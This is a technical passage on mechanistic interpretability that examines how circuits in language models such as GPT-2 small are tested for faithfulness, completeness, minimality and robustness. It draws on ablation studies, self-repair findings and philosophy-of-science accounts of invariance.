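Wang and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind for a whole circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, let $M$ be the full network, and let $C\setminus K$ be the circuit without a set of components $K$. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K \subseteq C$. With $K$ empty, this is just a measure of faithfulness. With other choices of $K$, it shows whether the circuit and the network respond alike to the same damage. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer and needs only one of them. A circuit that contains one route is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that route, nothing remains of the circuit, while the network still gets the answer by the other route, so the score is large.

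A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$, there is some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In a circuit that contains both routes, removing a component from one of them has no effect until the other route is gone.

The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of the possible sets $K$. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which built $K$ step by step to maximise the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the full network's logit difference. These sets mostly mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has a good explanation for why they matter so much.

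The completeness test revealed a weakness in the smaller circuit, which had come closer to the network's logit difference. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the full network did much better than this circuit, presumably because the circuit has no Backup Name Movers. But under the greedy search, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

The proposed circuit also passed the minimality test, but the standard was low. Knocking out each head had to change the logit difference by only 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$. That is about 0.036, which changes the odds between the two names by less than 4%. Wang and colleagues could also choose a different $K$ for each head, so a Backup Name Mover could pass because it matters when the heads in $K$ are knocked out, even if it does nothing in the intact model.

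### A network in which five of six parts look necessary

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates minimality with a small network in which necessity and sufficiency are completely separate. The network takes two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and always outputs $x_2$. It computes this output by combining the values of six components with XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal values cancel.

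| Component | Value | Output without this component |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ | 0 |
| $v_2$, $v_3$ | $x_1$ each | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| $v_4$, $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each | $x_1$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 | $x_2$, as before |

$v_1$ alone gives the right output, and so does the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no component, so no component is in every sufficient circuit. Yet someone who ablated the components one at a time would conclude that $v_1$ to $v_5$ are all necessary. Removing $v_2$ does damage only because $v_3$ is still there with nothing to cancel it, and removing both is harmless.

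Hadad and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strong grades of minimality. All four require the circuit to be faithful, which here means it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | Further requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ |
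| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2$, $v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The example for local minimality shows what is wrong with testing components singly. Each of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ looks indispensable, but one can drop $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. (For the weakest grade, Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$, but those five already meet the local standard.)

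Many circuit searches start with the full network and drop each component whose removal does no harm. In this network, such a search drops $v_6$ and then stops, because removing any one of the other five breaks the output. It returns five components, although $v_1$ alone works. The search misses this smaller circuit because adding a component can break a working circuit. Here $v_1$ works, $v_1$ with $v_2$ does not, and adding $v_3$ makes the circuit work again. If additions never did this, local minimality would guarantee subset-minimality. Any smaller working circuit would still work after all but one of the missing components were put back, so the last one could have been removed, which local minimality rules out. Hadad and colleagues use the term monotonicity for the condition that additions never break a working circuit, and their minimality guarantees depend on it.

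The tests for completeness and minimality don't single out one circuit here either. The components outside any faithful circuit cancel to 0, so removing the same $K$ from the circuit and the network always leaves their outputs equal. By the definitions of Wang and colleagues, $v_1$ alone, the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, and the five components $v_1$ to $v_5$ are therefore all faithful, complete and minimal.

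### Heads joined by AND and OR

Researchers can patch activations in either direction between a normal run and a corrupted one, such as a run on a prompt with different names, and the direction affects which components they find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two procedures noising and denoising. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the normal run and shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the normal run into the corrupted run and shows which are sufficient to restore it.

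Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a toy transformer that makes the difference easy to calculate. Two heads each output 1, and a later unit receives their sum $s$. In the AND version, the unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the OR version, it computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$. In the ADDER version, the second head outputs 1.5 instead of 1, and the unit outputs $s$.

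| Active heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads active and removes one. This reveals both AND heads, because removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, but it reveals neither OR head. Denoising starts with neither head active and restores one, which reveals both OR heads but neither AND head. Both procedures reveal the ADDER heads.

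Most automated searches use noising, so they miss heads in an OR arrangement, where either head is enough to produce the behaviour. When a greedy search removes the first head, nothing changes, so it leaves that head out. The second head then becomes essential, so the search keeps only that one, and the order of removal determines which head it keeps. A faster search uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each head while everything else stays intact. It finds neither head, because the OR unit's output is flat when both are active.

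The toy model also helps explain why faithful circuits leave out backups. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they call a circuit complete if the network loses the behaviour when the whole circuit is removed, a definition closer to necessity. The smallest complete circuit in this sense contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole even if it omits components that the behaviour also needs.

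Chen and colleagues recommend searching for circuits with both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. In the indirect-object task, OR connections into a head came almost entirely from heads of one class, while AND connections usually came from different classes. For example, several Induction heads fed the same S-Inhibition head through OR connections. This pattern would be expected if OR gates join interchangeable parts and AND gates join different steps.

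I would trust the labels less than the circuits, if only because the labels depend on the two searches returning equally many connections.

If the noising circuit is larger, some ADDER connections will look like ANDs. One search method found nearly equal numbers of the three types and another found mostly ADDERs, so the proportions partly reflect the method. Chen and colleagues also report that circuits from the combined search vary less between random seeds. But for one method they averaged two separate searches, which reduces random variation whether or not OR gates cause it.

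Even researchers who test by both removing and restoring components can miss all of them if they test only one at a time. Suppose a behaviour needs either heads $A_1$ and $A_2$ or heads $A_3$ and $A_4$. Removing any one head leaves the other pair working, and restoring any one head completes neither pair. The XOR network raises a different difficulty, because an extra active head can lower its output. Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, but in their versions of these gates an extra active head never lowers the output.

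Denoising can also overstate a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back the answer because that activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Noising the head would reveal that the neuron depends on it.

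### Self-repair

OR gates describe components that are always interchangeable, but some components in language models change what they do after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They named the eight most influential of these heads the Backup Name Movers. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two mostly copy the giver's name, which is the wrong answer.

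McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation, it should have been at least as large, because this ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later computations.

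In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation, or self-repair, at about 70%. If a layer contributes 2.0 to the logit and later layers make up 1.4 of it, ablating the layer lowers the logit by only 0.6. Dividing every result by 0.3 wouldn't correct for this, because the amount of self-repair varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues cite that finding from Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

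Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Some of what looks like repair after a layer is removed may be the absence of a correction that the next layer ordinarily makes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open-weight models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers intervened on the earlier layer, the later layer adjusted the strength of its correction.

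An ablation effect can therefore be smaller than a layer's direct contribution even when no backup component has compensated. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to a logit and the next layer normally takes back 0.4. Ablating the earlier layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by 1.6. That figure accurately measures what the layer adds after the correction, and the direct contribution of 2.0 overstates it. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern, but it could explain part of the gap between direct contributions and ablation effects in other models.

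### When an ablation breaks something else

An ablation can also make an irrelevant component look necessary. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every input and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h + s - 5)$, where $h$ is the head's output and $s$ is the signal that matters. The head carries no information about the input, but setting $h$ to zero switches the unit off whenever $s$ is 5 or less, so the head looks necessary. Replacing $h$ with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 5.

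Replacing a component's activity with its average doesn't always solve the problem, because the average can also put the network into a state it doesn't normally reach. The behaviour may then fail even if it doesn't need the component, much as a zebra finch can lose its song when a brain area the song doesn't require is suddenly silenced.

Patching in activations from another real input is usually safer, but it tests a narrower claim. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two leaders. A component that makes the model answer with a country does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it has no effect and it looks unnecessary.

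### Necessity for a particular input

For Joshi and colleagues, necessity is a counterfactual claim about one input, so an average ablation effect doesn't establish it. For a set of components $S$ and a prompt $x_0$, they write the claim as

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

which means that the output for this prompt would have been different with the activations of $S$ set to zero.

Suppose ablating a head lowers the average probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. If the probability fell to 0.6 on every prompt, the right answer is still the most probable one everywhere, so the model doesn't need the head to get any of the prompts right. The average would also be 0.6 if the probability stayed at 0.9 on two thirds of the prompts and fell to 0 on the rest, but then the model needs the head to get a third of the prompts right.

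An ablation on a single prompt isn't enough for Joshi and colleagues either, because the external factors behind the original run must also stay fixed. Rerunning the same prompt with the ablation in place does keep them fixed under the causal model that McGrath and colleagues use, where the input is the only external factor and fixed functions determine everything else. If the network samples its words at random, the experimenter must also reuse the same random numbers. The objection therefore holds for averages, but it seems too strict for the output of a single run.

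The experimenter still has two choices to make when rerunning the model. The first is what to replace an activation with, since a head may be necessary when its activation is set to zero but not when it is set to an average. The second is whether to let later components react. Letting them react shows what the model can do without the Name Movers, which look almost dispensable because the Backup Name Movers take over. If the experimenter instead holds later components at their original values, the drop in performance equals what the Name Movers contributed directly in the original run. Both results are correct because they measure different things.

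### Conclusions that an ablation can support

Joshi and colleagues recommend noising and denoising together as a practical step. The combinations of results have different explanations.

| After removing the component | After restoring only the component | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour stays lost | It works jointly with others, or its removal damaged something else |
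| Behaviour fails | Behaviour returns | It makes a large contribution of its own, or the other parts act through it |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns | It is one of several interchangeable routes |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour stays lost | The model doesn't use it, or it matters only as part of a group |

If replacing a head's activation with values from other real inputs destroys the behaviour on nearly every prompt, and doing the same to comparable heads does not, then the model depends on that head for those prompts. Testing unrelated tasks would show whether the damage is specific to that behaviour. For example, the first layer's MLP in GPT-2 small is necessary for the indirect-object task, but we learn little from this about how the model does the task if it needs the same MLP for most other text.

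If the behaviour survives when a component is ablated, that result supports a much weaker conclusion than a failure would. Before calling the component unused, a researcher should measure its direct contribution and ablate it together with components that might replace it. No one can test every group of components in a large model, so researchers can usually claim only that they found no group in which the component matters.

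How much effort to spend on backup components depends on the purpose. An explanation of how GPT-2 small normally picks "Mary" can reasonably concentrate on the Name Movers and treat their backups as secondary. But anyone trying to stop the model from picking "Mary" has to account for the backups too, because ablating the Name Movers alone leaves 95% of the logit difference in place.

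## Invariance: which changes an explanation should survive

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit on sentences from 15 templates, and we can't tell from those results whether it would work on a sixteenth. An explanation is invariant over a range of changes if it stays accurate when they occur. A complete list of a network's computations would hold for every input, but nobody could understand it, and anything simpler will fail on some inputs. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes matter. Philosophers and statisticians have also studied this problem in other sciences.

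### Generalisations that hold over a limited range

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) requires an explanatory generalisation to be invariant under interventions, rather than to be a law of nature. Many philosophers have held that every explanation needs a law, and that laws have no exceptions, but most generalisations in biology and economics have exceptions and still seem to explain things. An intervention on $X$ changes $X$ so that any resulting change in $Y$ comes about only through $X$. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but setting the dial by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the barometer can't explain the storm. The ideal gas law still holds when someone heats a gas, at least over some range, so it can explain a rise in pressure.

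Woodward requires a generalisation to hold under some interventions, not all. One of his examples, from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, is the relation between how far a driver presses the accelerator and the car's speed on a flat, dry road. A hill, a headwind or clean spark plugs would change this relation. The relation still explains the car's speed under the original conditions, though less deeply than engineering principles that also hold on hills.

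Woodward also separates changes to the variables that a generalisation mentions from changes to background conditions. A generalisation can easily survive background changes. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would stay true wherever Mars was, but putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime. A claim about a circuit can likewise look robust because it has only been tested against background changes. If the claim is that a head copies the recipient's name, a thousand sentences with new shops and gardens test it much less than a few that change who the recipient is.

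### Parts that change with the whole

Woodward's account is about causes and effects, but a circuit is part of the network whose behaviour it explains. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver extended the account to parts and wholes with a condition called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and vice versa. For example, a roundworm backs away when touched on the head. Experimenters can disable a touch neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or touch the worm and record from the neuron. Both dependencies need to hold only "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", so the range of conditions is again part of the claim.

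Critics replied that nobody can intervene on a whole without also changing its parts, so such interventions break Woodward's rule that an intervention must act through one variable alone. *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (Kistler, 2025) accepts this objection. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) answers it by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output. Experimenters then test whether the part lies causally between the two. In a language model, this means changing the prompt to see whether a component's activation changes, and changing the activation to see whether the output changes.

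Craver and colleagues add that the activity experimenters produce in a part must match the activity that the input normally produces there. Overstimulating the worm's touch neuron can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so the neuron's death does not help explain how the worm responds to touch. Ma and colleagues did not meet this condition when they steered along a feature at twice its maximum activation.

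Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised account reduces the relation between part and whole to ordinary causation. That hardly matters for a network, because researchers want to know the causal steps from prompt to output. They also object that the account gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant, which is a real limitation. Removing one kidney doesn't stop the body from regulating its blood concentration, because the other kidney compensates, much as backup heads do in a network.

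### Relations that keep their form across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a statistical test. They assume data from several environments, which are sets of observations made under different conditions. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes of a target $Y$, then in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

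where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ stay the same. The causes themselves may vary in any way, but nothing may intervene on $Y$ directly. A correlation between $Y$ and a cue need not be stable in this way.

Suppose that $Y$ equals the content plus noise of variance 1, and that the cue equals the content plus separate noise of its own.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
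|---|---|---|
| Variance of the content | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the cue's own noise | 0.25 | 4 |
| Slope when predicting $Y$ from the content | 1 | 1 |
| Slope when predicting $Y$ from the cue | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance of $Y$ | 2 | 5 |

The method tests every set of predictors, including the empty set, and rejects those whose relation to $Y$ differs between environments. Here it rejects the cue alone because the slope changes, and the empty set because the variance of $Y$ changes. The content alone passes, and so does the content together with the cue, whose coefficient is then zero. The method reports only the predictors shared by all the sets that pass, which here is the content. If each test has significance level $\alpha$, the probability that the method reports any predictor that isn't a true cause is at most $\alpha$.

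With only one environment, the empty set always fits, so the method cannot identify any causes. Adding environments can only help it identify more causes, and merging environments can lose some. If a researcher mixed A and B in equal parts, the cue would have a slope of 0.54, with no second slope to compare it with.

### A definition for circuits and features

For a network, an environment can be a set of prompts that differs from another set in its template, subject or language. Let $F_e(H)$ be the faithfulness of an explanation $H$ in environment $e$. Then $H$ is robust over a set of environments $E$ at level $\tau$ if

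$$F_e(H) \geq \tau \quad \text{for every } e \in E.$$

The usual faithfulness score $f$ can exceed 1, so it is safer to use $F = 1 - |1 - f|$, which turns 1.2 into 0.8. For a feature, $F$ could measure how accurately its label predicts where it fires. For a proposed algorithm, $F$ could be the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In each case $H$ has to stay fixed across environments. A researcher who searches for a new circuit in every environment is testing only the weaker claim that each environment has a circuit.

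Suppose a circuit scores 0.95 on the template where researchers found it, 0.90 on paraphrases and 0.30 on questions. It is not robust at $\tau = 0.8$. The plain average of the three scores is 0.72, which is low enough to suggest a problem. But if 60% of the test prompts use the original template, 35% are paraphrases and 5% are questions, the average is 0.90, which hides the failure on questions. A score for one environment is usually an average too, so an environment is worth dividing further when there is reason to expect scores to differ within it, for example with the order of the names.

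### When the network fails

The definition doesn't depend on how well the network does its task. Zhou and colleagues, for example, attribute many errors on negated prompts to late attention heads that promote the same words with or without the negation. That account remains correct on the negated prompts because it leads us to expect errors there. Conversely, an explanation can fail while accuracy stays the same, if the network keeps answering correctly under a new template but uses different heads to do it.

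Williams and colleagues recommend studying patterns of breakdown because two algorithms that both give the right answer on ordinary inputs may make different mistakes on unusual ones.

Faithfulness ratios work badly in such tests because a failing network's logit difference may be close to the fully ablated baseline, making the denominator nearly zero. Comparing the circuit's answers with the network's on each prompt, including those the network gets wrong, avoids this problem.

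*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used mechanisms to predict whether a model would answer correctly. One method checks whether the mechanism's key variables are present in the model's activations, and another predicts correctness from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods using features chosen without regard to their causal role. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to inputs on which the model fails. Predicting which wrong answer the model will give would be a harder test of the explanation.

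### Changes to the input and changes to the network

The condition that nothing may intervene on the target suggests sorting the changes by whether they alter the network's weights. A new prompt doesn't, so the network can still perform the same computations. Further training does, and a network trained from another random seed has different weights from the start, so an explanation of one trained network need not hold in either case.

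| Change | Example | Must a claim about one trained network survive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "handed" instead of "gave" | Yes, if the claim is about content |
| Template | A question instead of a statement | Yes, unless the claim is limited to certain templates |
| Complexity | Four names instead of two | Up to the stated limit |
| Domain | Contracts instead of everyday stories | If the claim covers both |
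| Language | French instead of English | If the claim covers both |
| Further training | Fine-tuning on conversations | No, but researchers must retest it before applying it to the new version |
| Random seed | The same training from other initial weights | No |
| Model | A larger model or another design | No |

Woodward uses a spring to make a similar distinction. A version of Hooke's law that describes one kind of spring could hold for a wide range of stretches even if the universe contained only one such spring. Finding more springs that obey it would make the law more general but wouldn't improve the explanation of the first spring. (Woodward calls this kind of generality "scope", a word also used for the range of inputs an explanation covers.) By the same reasoning, an account of GPT-2 small can be excellent even if no other model works that way. But someone who claims that language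 models in general use a certain algorithm to identify indirect objects has to test other seeds and models.

An explanation should also survive a change of random seed in the researcher's tool, since training a second SAE on the same network doesn't change the network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. In that case, a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about one feature.

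### Robust explanations and robust methods

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, extend this idea to changes of method. They call an explanation robust if different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same case and different explanations of different cases. They also require each method to be robust by itself. To test this, a researcher chooses one measure of distance between cases (inputs with their outputs) and another between explanations. Cases closer together than a set threshold must get similar explanations, and cases further apart than a second threshold must get clearly different ones.

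Some saliency maps violate the condition on similar cases, because adding a constant to the input data changes the map even when the prediction stays the same. The maps that looked alike for trained and randomised networks violate a version of the other condition that compares whole networks. Schuster and Boge accept that several methods can agree and all be wrong. Their conceptual study leaves open how often explanations that meet their criteria are correct.

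The criteria fit mechanistic explanations less well than saliency maps. Swapping two names barely changes a prompt, but in GPT-2 small it changes the circuit, so a method that correctly reports this could violate the condition on similar cases. Prompts with different names and answers can also share a circuit, which could violate the condition on different cases. Schuster and Boge require that condition to hold only with high probability, and they let researchers choose the distance between cases to suit the context. But the right distance here would measure how differently the network processes two prompts, which is what the method is supposed to find out. Testing faithfulness avoids this circularity because it compares an explanation with what the network does, not with other explanations.

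### The same algorithm in different components

Hu and colleagues report that in work by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. The change in components is less surprising given that swapping all the weights of two attention heads in the same layer leaves a transformer's output exactly the same, so training doesn't favor one head over the other for a given function. During further training, a function can also shift gradually from one head to another without changing the model's answers.

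To describe such cases, we can split an explanation into an algorithm $A$ and a map $\pi$ that assigns its steps to components. The components are invariant if one map works everywhere:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall e \in E: \; F_e(A,\pi) \geq \tau.$$

The algorithm is invariant if every environment has some map that works:

$$\forall e \in E \;\; \exists \pi_e: \; F_e(A,\pi_e) \geq \tau.$$

Invariant components imply an invariant algorithm, but the same algorithm can run on different components. Anyone who plans to ablate a particular head needs the components to be invariant. An invariant algorithm may be enough for predicting what the model will do.

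Two networks can reasonably count as having the same mechanism if they compute the same intermediate quantities and changing those quantities has the same effects in both. Equal outputs aren't enough, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the level of detail. In GPT-2 small, the same late head selects the recipient whichever order the names appear in, but it uses different information for each order, so the mechanism is the same in a coarse description but not in a detailed one. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is the true one and that researchers should choose a level to suit their purpose.

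That freedom allows explanations that are too general. "It finds the right name" is true of every network that succeeds at the task, but we can't use it to predict what any intervention would do. Searching for a new map in every environment also gives a wrong algorithm more chances to pass. Researchers can limit this risk by fixing the search procedure in advance and testing each map on prompts they didn't use to find it.

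### Choosing the environments

Any choice of $E$ is a hypothesis about which changes could break the explanation. Woodward observes that the important changes differ between sciences and that scientists learn from experience which ones matter. Economists expect a basic generalisation about people's choices to survive changes in prices and information, but they accept that brain surgery would break it. Interpretability researchers have less experience, though they already know that layout, negation and the order of names can matter.

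People are also likely to pick changes that seem natural to them. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues, who define interpretability by the transformations under which an explanation should keep its meaning. A list of environments has the same weakness. Few readers would notice an extra space in a prompt, but it can change the tokens the model receives.

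Comparing environments can't reveal a cue that accompanies the content in all of them. The method of Peters and colleagues reports no cause in this situation, because the content and the cue each pass its test as the only predictor, and the sets that pass have no variable in common. The definition of robustness for a single explanation doesn't have this safeguard. A researcher who tests only "it follows the cue" will get a high score everywhere, even if the network follows the content. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts and provably recover the concepts that vary between them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't recover either one separately.

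An explanation can be good even if it holds only over a small $E$. Woodward imagines that the Phillips curve, an inverse relation between inflation and unemployment, had held under government interventions in the United States from 1870 to 1970 and at no other time. It could still have explained why unemployment fell after the government raised inflation in 1915. Similarly, an account of GPT-2 small that covers only prompts with the recipient first may be completely right about those prompts. But researchers must be able to tell which prompts are in scope without looking at the scores, as they can with "prompts that mention the recipient first". If the scope were defined as "prompts on which the circuit is faithful", any explanation would count as robust.

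## Circuits tested on inputs they were not found on

An automated circuit search usually takes a set of prompts for one task and returns one circuit. It scores every edge between components by how much the edge affects the output on each prompt, averages the scores across prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. This works well if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. But suppose edge A scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the reverse, and edge C scores 0.3 on every prompt. A search that keeps two edges will choose A and B, which average 0.5 each. The resulting circuit combines two methods that the model never uses together, and it leaves out the only edge that matters on every prompt.

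### One circuit from two tasks

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao created such a mixture on purpose. Their four tasks were the indirect-object task, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (tracking which things in a text belong together). An entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then continue "Box D contains the". They searched for circuits on each task alone and on half-and-half mixtures of two tasks, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

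| Prompts in the search | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are almost useless on each other's prompts. But the circuit from the mixture matches the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Someone who treated the mixture as a single task would have taken the mixture circuit's scores as good evidence for a single mechanism.

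Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it still scores 0.92 on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was therefore unnecessary for that score. A limit of 5% of the edges left enough room for two mechanisms, and a reader could not tell from a high score that both were there.

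### Variants of the same task

An ordinary dataset for one task could be a mixture too. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, which differed in complexity (two names or three), syntax (which name comes first) or domain ("Mary" or "Person X"). They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 others. A circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ fails to transfer to variant $j$ if its shortfall

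$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

is larger than they would expect from chance differences between sets of test prompts. Here $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ contains the test prompts of variant $j$, so the standard of comparison is that variant's own circuit. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in one respect.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
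|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals aren't a success rate for circuits in general. Eight variants differ in which list position the question is about, which makes 28 possible pairs per model, and seven list lengths make another 21. The same few circuits therefore appear in many pairs. The individual rows are more informative. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred both ways, while those for indirect objects did so in only 3 of 21 pairs.

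One-way transfer was the most common result. It could mean that one variant requires everything the other does and more, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The most striking example comes from lists of eight objects in eight boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though the prompts can be identical except for the letter of the box in the question.

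Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily as the positions got further apart, to 0.41 for the first and eighth. But over all 136 pairs, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

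*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for distinguishing living things from objects transferred well in some settings where only the data or only the type of answer changed. The circuits often failed when both changed, even though the full model could still do the task.

Whether two prompts belong to the same task is also a matter of judgement. One of the indirect-object variants ends "John was given a drink by", and the answer is "Mary". Mary is now the giver, so a model should succeed if it picks the name that isn't repeated but fail if it picks the recipient. If a circuit doesn't transfer to this variant, the reason may be that the variant is a different task.

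### What a failed transfer can mean

A circuit can fail on a new variant for at least three reasons, and they call for different responses.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong | It also fails on the original variant when an experiment separates the cue from the content, or one corrected account covers both variants |
| The model uses several mechanisms | Repeated searches on one variant return circuits that work there and keep failing on the other variant |
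| The discovery method is unstable | Repeated searches on one variant return circuits that differ as much, and fail as often, as circuits from different variants |

Rai and colleagues estimated the margin for chance by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the searches, so some of the smaller shortfalls could be due to an unstable search. Instability is a much less plausible explanation of the entity-binding result, because an erratic search would not produce circuits that become steadily less similar as the positions move apart.

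*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, and one of its examples shows that this search can be unstable. For one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, a search on the prompt itself did not find a faithful circuit, but searches on other prompts found small circuits that were faithful for this one. Whatever mechanism the model used for this prompt was present when it processed the prompt, so the search must have missed it. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients that estimate each edge's effect, and to scoring edges one at a time although they act in combination. In a similar comparison of 500-edge circuits, 66 edges appeared in every circuit, and another 23 were missing only from the circuit found on the original prompt.

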